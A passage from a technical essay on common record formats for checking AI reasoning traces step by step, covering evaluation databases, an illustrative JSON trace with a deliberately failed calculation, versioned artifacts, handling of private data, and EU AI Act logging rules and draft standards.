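| ATIF | 835,187 | 2,371,530 |
| Trajectory, full tool results | 211,923 | 1,938,450 |
| Trajectory, default settings | 170,934 | 727,516 |

Letta makes the Trajectory format, a rival to ATIF, and chose the sessions itself. It designed Trajectory for agents that learn by reading past sessions, and it says ATIF is intended for full replay and benchmarking. Trajectory's smaller files therefore suit Letta's purpose but may not help a checker.

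Trajectory drops duplicate data, records of events in the user interface and encrypted reasoning. A checker loses nothing when duplicates are removed, but by default the format also shortens long tool results. The Codex files are 69% smaller than the ATIF versions under the default settings, but only 18% smaller with full results. If a test log ends with "2 failed" and the conversion cuts off that line, a checker can no longer refute the claim that all the tests passed.

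### The same benchmark with different scores

Comparisons can go wrong even when evaluators score only final answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another. The evaluators had used different harnesses, the code that runs a model on a benchmark and grades its answers. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, results for nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 percentage points.

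Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for such results. By May 2026 it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that had used 31 different formats. Each record has up to five parts:

- **Source:** who ran the evaluation, whether they developed the model, and whether the result comes from a new run or a published document.
- **Model:** its name and how the evaluator accessed it, including the hosting service or the software that ran it.
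- **Settings:** the temperature, the number of samples and similar choices.
- **Results:** the scores, their range and uncertainty, and whether higher or lower is better.
- **Individual attempts:** an optional file with prompts, outputs and scores, which can also hold an agent's messages and tool calls.

The record should include the hosting service because the same model can give different results on different services. It should also indicate whether higher or lower scores are better, since 0.31 could be good on a test of toxic language but poor on a coding test.

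Published results often lack these details. IBM Research reports that model providers named the hosting service only 2% of the time and gave settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records but mark unknown settings as missing instead of assuming a default. When two results conflict, as with LLaMA, the database keeps both, and nobody can overwrite either one unnoticed.

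Perplexity results in the database have much the same problem as SVR. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and researchers had reported it per token, per word and per byte. These units give different numbers for the same model and text, just as different step boundaries give different SVR values for the same reasoning.

A related project, *Evaluation Cards*, adds an indicator of whether scores are comparable, along with others for reproducibility and missing documentation. It covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models.

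Batzner and colleagues' format alone would not make two step scores comparable, because its standard settings cover how the model ran but not how its trace was divided and checked. The optional file of individual attempts is more useful. If it contains the full traces, another group can divide them all into steps by one rule, run one checker on them and recalculate the scores.

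## What a common format would have to contain

Another group can repeat a step-level check only if the record holds everything the checker needs. LRAT logs contain dependencies but no tool results, while ATIF files contain tool results but don't link claims to the results that support them. A format for many kinds of system would need dependencies, tool results and several other fields. Nwadike and colleagues leave the choice of fields open, and one way to choose them is to start from the checks that evaluators want to run.

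### Fields and the checks they allow

| Field | Check that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Fixed problem statement | Whether the trace solves the problem that the evaluator set |
| Step ID and type | Which step a verdict belongs to, and which kind of check to run |
| Dependencies | Whether a step follows from what it cites, and which later steps rest on a failed one |
| Claim | Whether the step is right, since there is no definite statement to test |
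| Justification | Whether the rule, calculation or source supports the claim |
| State before and after | Recomputing the change, and testing conditions that must always hold |
| Tool arguments and results | Comparing claims with what the tool returned, and replaying the call |
| Checker name, version and verdict | Repeating the check, and telling a proof checker's verdict from a judge's |
| Model settings and budgets | Whether two systems ran under comparable conditions |
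| Link to the raw record | Whether the steps match what the system originally wrote |
| List of omissions and rewrites | Whether something missing from the trace never happened or was left out |

The evaluator should write the problem statement, including the facts the trace may use, so that a solver's misreading of the problem can't become part of the statement.

Verdicts work best when stored separately from the steps. Two groups can then add verdicts on the same trace without altering its steps, so any hash of the steps stays the same.

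Readers need the budget field to compare systems fairly, and also to tell whether a system used an explicit "stop" action or ran out of tokens. For tasks with this action, Nwadike and colleagues suggest reporting how often a system stops too early or too late.

### An example record

The record below is an illustration, not an existing standard. A client owns 40 Alphabet shares and buys 10 more, and the model must decide whether the holding stays within a $9,000 limit. The trace has two computed states (s1 and s3), a tool call (s2) and a proof step (s4).

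```
{
  "problem": {
    "text": "A client with 40 Alphabet shares buys 10 more.
             Is the holding within the $9,000 limit?",
    "facts": {"p1": "shares = 40", "p2": "bought = 10", "p3": "limit = 9000"}
  },
  "run": {"model": "model-x", "temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 4000},
  "steps": [
    {"id": "s1.v1", "type": "state", "uses": ["p1", "p2"],
     "claim": "shares = 50", "justification": "shares + bought",
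     "before": {"shares": 40}, "after": {"shares": 50}},

    {"id": "s2.v1", "type": "tool", "uses": [],
     "claim": "price = 185.35", "justification": "result of this call",
     "call": {"name": "get_price", "arguments": {"ticker": "GOOGL"}},
     "result": {"price": 185.35}},

    {"id": "s3.v1", "type": "state", "uses": ["s1.v1", "s2.v1"],
     "claim": "value = 7414", "justification": "shares * price",
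     "before": {"shares": 50, "price": 185.35},
     "after": {"shares": 50, "price": 185.35, "value": 7414}},

    {"id": "s4.v1", "type": "proof", "uses": ["s3.v1", "p3"],
     "claim": "value <= limit", "justification": "substitute and compare"}
  ],
  "answer": {"text": "yes", "uses": ["s4.v1"]},
  "verdicts": [
    {"step": "s1.v1", "checker": "recompute 1.2", "verdict": "pass"},
    {"step": "s2.v1", "checker": "match-result 1.0", "verdict": "pass"},
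    {"step": "s3.v1", "checker": "recompute 1.2", "verdict": "fail"},
    {"step": "s4.v1", "checker": "rules 2.0", "verdict": "blocked"}
  ],
  "raw": {"file": "run-17.log", "hash": "9e41"},
  "changes": {"omitted": ["system message"], "rewritten": []}
}
```

The checker first compares the problem with the evaluator's own copy. It then confirms that every ID under `uses` belongs to a fact or an earlier step.

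Next it checks the steps in order. For s1, it adds 10 to 40 and gets 50, so the step passes. For s2, it compares the claim with the tool's result. They match, so the step passes, although the price of $185.35 could still be wrong.

Step s3 gives the right formula, shares times price. The checker takes the two values from the state before the step and gets 50 × 185.35 = 9,267.50. The record has 7,414, so the checker rejects the step. (The model seems to have used the old number of shares, since 40 × 185.35 = 7,414.)

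For s4, the checker puts the recorded numbers into the claim and gets 7,414 ≤ 9,000, which is true. The step follows from its premises, but one of them has failed, so the checker marks it "blocked" instead of "pass". The answer "yes" depends on s4, so it has no support. Without the `uses` field, the checker would have passed s4 and had no way to connect the bad multiplication to the answer.

### Replacing a step

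The model can now correct s3, but the record has to show what happened to the old version. If the model overwrites it, the evidence of the error disappears. If the model adds a second s3 and leaves the first unmarked, the trace contains two values for the same holding, and a later step could use either.

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, propose a data model for this problem. Their "artifacts" are work products such as evidence summaries, decision criteria and plans, which are usually larger than a single step. Each artifact has an ID, its content and its dependencies, as well as these fields:

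- **Family** groups all versions of the same thing.
- **Role** gives its purpose, such as "decision criteria".
- **Scope** defines where a version counts as current, such as one project or one scenario.
- **Status** is active, superseded or historical.
- **Lineage** records which process produced it, what it replaced and what replaced it.

In the main example, a system writes a memo on expanding telehealth. After the first draft, someone adds the condition that the first year must not increase the budget. The system saves the updated criteria as `criteria:v2`, which supersedes `criteria:v1`. It then redoes the plan, recommendation and memo because they depend on the criteria, but keeps the evidence summary, which doesn't.

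The same method works for the share problem:

```
{"id": "s3.v2", "status": "active", "supersedes": ["s3.v1"],
 "uses": ["s1.v1", "s2.v1"], "claim": "value = 9267.50"}

{"id": "s4.v2", "status": "active", "supersedes": ["s4.v1"],
 "uses": ["s3.v2", "p3"], "claim": "value > limit"}
```

A program follows the links forward from s3.v1, finds that s4.v1 and the answer depended on it, and marks both as out of date. The new answer is "no". Any later step that needs the value of the holding gets s3.v2, while s3.v1 stays in the record for anyone who wants to count the model's mistakes.

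Rosen and Rosen distinguish superseding updates, which replace earlier steps, from additive ones, which leave earlier work valid. Looking up the price of Alphabet's other class of shares would be additive. Values with different scopes can be current at the same time, for example if the model also works out what would happen if the client sold five shares. But if two versions are active for the same role and scope, and that role allows only one, the system has to report a conflict rather than silently pick one.

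A step's status is also separate from its verdict. If the share price changes tomorrow, a new lookup will supersede s2.v1, even though s2.v1 was correct when the model wrote it. A step can also be active but wrong if nobody has checked it yet.

In a companion paper, Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, describe a way to detect outdated work automatically. Each unit of work v gets a key:

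kᵥ = h(σᵥ, xᵥ, {kᵤ})

Here h is a hash function, σᵥ is the specification of the work, xᵥ is a hash of its inputs, and {kᵤ} is the set of keys of the units it directly depends on. If the client had bought 12 shares instead of 10, the keys of s1, s3 and s4 would change but that of s2 would not, so the system could reuse the price and redo the rest.

The key can't detect a wrong result if the inputs haven't changed. s3.v1 and s3.v2 have the same key under this formula because they have the same instruction and inputs. A system that relied on keys alone could restore the rejected 7,414, so it also needs the status field.

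### How far anyone has tested this

*Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* proposes measures for testing its data model but reports no experiment on it. Let G be the set of items that a change should affect and R the set that the system revised. Precision is the share of R that belongs to G, and recall is the share of G that appears in R. For the error in s3, G contains s3, s4 and the answer. A system that revised all three but also repeated the price lookup would have a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1. A system that corrected s3 and the answer but left the old s4 in place would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3.

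The companion paper has a small experiment on the underlying idea of following dependencies. GPT-5.2 updated a telehealth memo in three runs under each of three conditions. In the first, an ordinary agent received the old memo and the current sources. In the second, it also received a description of what had changed. In the third, the software had the dependency graph and redid only the affected parts.

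The first task changed staff recruitment information that was irrelevant to the memo. The graph-based system left the memo untouched in all three runs, while the ordinary agents rewrote it every time. The agent without the description added irrelevant recruitment material in two of three runs, and the agent with the description did so in all three. The second task changed the criteria. Every memo reflected the new criteria, but only the graph-based system kept the memo fully consistent with its source documents, scoring 1.00 compared with 0.50 for both ordinary agents. The graph-based system took 73.6 seconds, roughly twice as long as the others.

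These results are weak evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere. The graph-based system received a correct dependency graph and a plan of what to redo, so it was almost certain to leave an unrelated memo alone. In a reasoning trace, the model would usually have to supply the dependencies itself, and if it missed one, an outdated step would stay in use. The experiment also didn't test scopes or conflicts between versions.

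### One schema or a core with extensions

If every domain used a single schema, one program could read every trace, and developers would not have to interpret private fields. Extensions tend to bring such fields back, as NVIDIA's additions to ATIF did.

The argument for extensions is that a checker can detect many errors only if the format includes fields specific to one domain. In the share example, a price has a currency and a time, and a checker with those fields could reject a comparison between a price in euros and a limit in dollars. A Lean proof needs neither field, but it does need a list of axioms.

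Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *StructureClaw*, provide some evidence from structural engineering. Their agents build a structural model in a shared schema that covers geometry, materials, supports, loads and units, and then analyze it. Validation records stay linked to the model they check, and analysis results to the model and software that produced them. Nine language models attempted each of 50 standard tasks three times, first with only a general structural skill and the requested analysis, and then with specialized skills as well.

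With the general skill alone, 87.0% of the runs passed the check for whether a structural model was present, but only 25.0% produced a model that matched the reference structure, and 22.0% passed every required check. With the specialized skills, 84.1% matched the reference and 82.9% passed every required check. The two setups differed in guidance, expected outputs and validation, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the schema. But it does show how much a general check can miss, because most of the general-skill runs that passed the first check had built the wrong structure. Detecting this required comparing supports, loads and similar details with a reference.

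The specialized parts also worked in another system. Qin and colleagues connected the same engineering tools to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. With the model GLM-5.2, OpenClaw passed every check in 96.7% of runs, compared with 97.3% in their own system, but took nearly twice as long.

A small core with extensions seems the better choice, as long as checkers handle unfamiliar extensions safely. Each extension should have a name, a version and a public definition. If a checker doesn't recognize an extension, it should report the fields that extension adds as "not checked", because a "pass" would imply that it had checked them.

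The core also has to leave room for unfinished work. Rosen and Rosen warn that a rigid schema can force unsettled ideas into a fixed structure too early, and the result can satisfy the schema without meaning much. They also warn that splitting work too finely makes it harder to review and revise. They would give something its own record if later steps will use it, a person will want to inspect it, or it is likely to change. The share price meets all three conditions, while a remark such as "let me check this" meets none.

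### Steps written by the solver or by a translator

When the solver writes its own steps, an evaluator can run intervention tests on them. The solver can also cite the facts its steps are meant to use, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess which ones they are. Leng and colleagues found that the format needn't reduce a small model's performance.

A translator can convert traces from systems that never learned the format, including old traces. It can also split every system's work into steps by the same rule, which makes step scores easier to compare. But it may correct the solver's errors as it translates. If the solver wrote "40 × 185.35 = 7,414, so yes" when it should have multiplied by 50, the translator might write 50 × 185.35 = 9,267.50, which would remove the error from the trace.

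A format can allow both solver-written and translated steps if each step is labeled with its author. A translated step should also include the translator's name and version and a reference to the exact passage in the raw record. Evaluators could then compare a sample of translated steps with the original text and report how often the translator changed the meaning. Leaderboards should report scores for solver-written and translated steps separately because they measure different things.

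### Full detail or short logs

Short logs take less work to write than full ones but are harder to check. The compromise used with SAT solvers is elaboration, in which a tool fills in the detail missing from a short log. This works only when the missing detail follows from what the log contains.

In the example, the solver could leave out the state after s1, because any program can add 10 to 40. But the log needs to include the price in s2, because a later lookup will probably return a different number and the original can't be recomputed. The same goes for a deleted file or a random choice. A sensible rule would let solvers omit anything a checker can recompute from the record, and require the full result of anything that came from outside.

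The elaborated version should list what the elaborator added. Otherwise a reader might take those details for the solver's own work.

### Open records or private data

An open record would let anyone repeat a check, try a better checker or notice a problem that nobody was looking for. But it would also expose personal data and the reasoning that companies keep hidden.

One compromise is to replace a private value with its hash, as in Cardillo's format for signed logs. A trusted auditor who has the original can then confirm that it matches the hash. But someone without the original could work out a short value by trying every possibility. A share price below $1,000 has at most 100,000 possible values in whole cents, so a program could hash them all and find the match in moments. Adding a long random string to the value before hashing prevents this, provided only the auditor receives the string.

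A checker without the private value can't test the steps that use it. If the record hid the price in s2, an outside checker would have to mark s3 and s4 as "not checked". The evaluator should report how many steps were not checked, because a company could otherwise improve its score by hiding the steps most likely to fail.

For proprietary reasoning, Rosen and Rosen suggest keeping the work products that others need to inspect and revise, and leaving out the model's private chain of thought. That is enough to check whether a published argument is valid, but not whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning.

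### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and helping organizations monitor the operation of the systems they use.

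The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

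These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same.

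Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other laws set a different period, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. If a provider deletes its logs after six months, links from structured traces to their raw records will stop working.

Article 12 concerns events and doesn't require anyone to record or check the claims, justifications or dependencies in a reasoning trace. It also covers only high-risk systems, so most benchmark runs fall outside it. The example record wouldn't satisfy the list for biometric systems, because it doesn't give times of use or name anyone who verified the result.

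*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* interprets the article more broadly. It argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems make decisions together. It proposes also recording when authority passes between the person and the system, when the person exercises oversight, how the two clear up misunderstandings and who owns the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice. Such records would help establish who made a decision, but a checker would still need the steps themselves to test the reasoning behind it.

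### Draft standards for AI logs

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details, the international ISO/IEC 24970 on logging by AI systems and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. Once the EU has adopted the European standard for this purpose, systems that follow it will be presumed to comply. In June 2026 the international standard was still in final draft and the European one was still open for comment.

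StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard as covering common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events. The outline of an earlier draft, in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their results, signs of bias, and changes in a model's behavior over time. The outline also distinguishes required from recommended information and has separate sections on access for third parties, users and providers. A common trace format could divide access in a similar way to protect private data.

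The European draft follows Article 12 closely. The outline in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) groups events by the article's purposes and adds a section on biometric systems. Neither outline has a heading for reasoning steps, the dependencies between them or verdicts on them. To include a step-level trace in such a log, a developer would have to define those fields separately.
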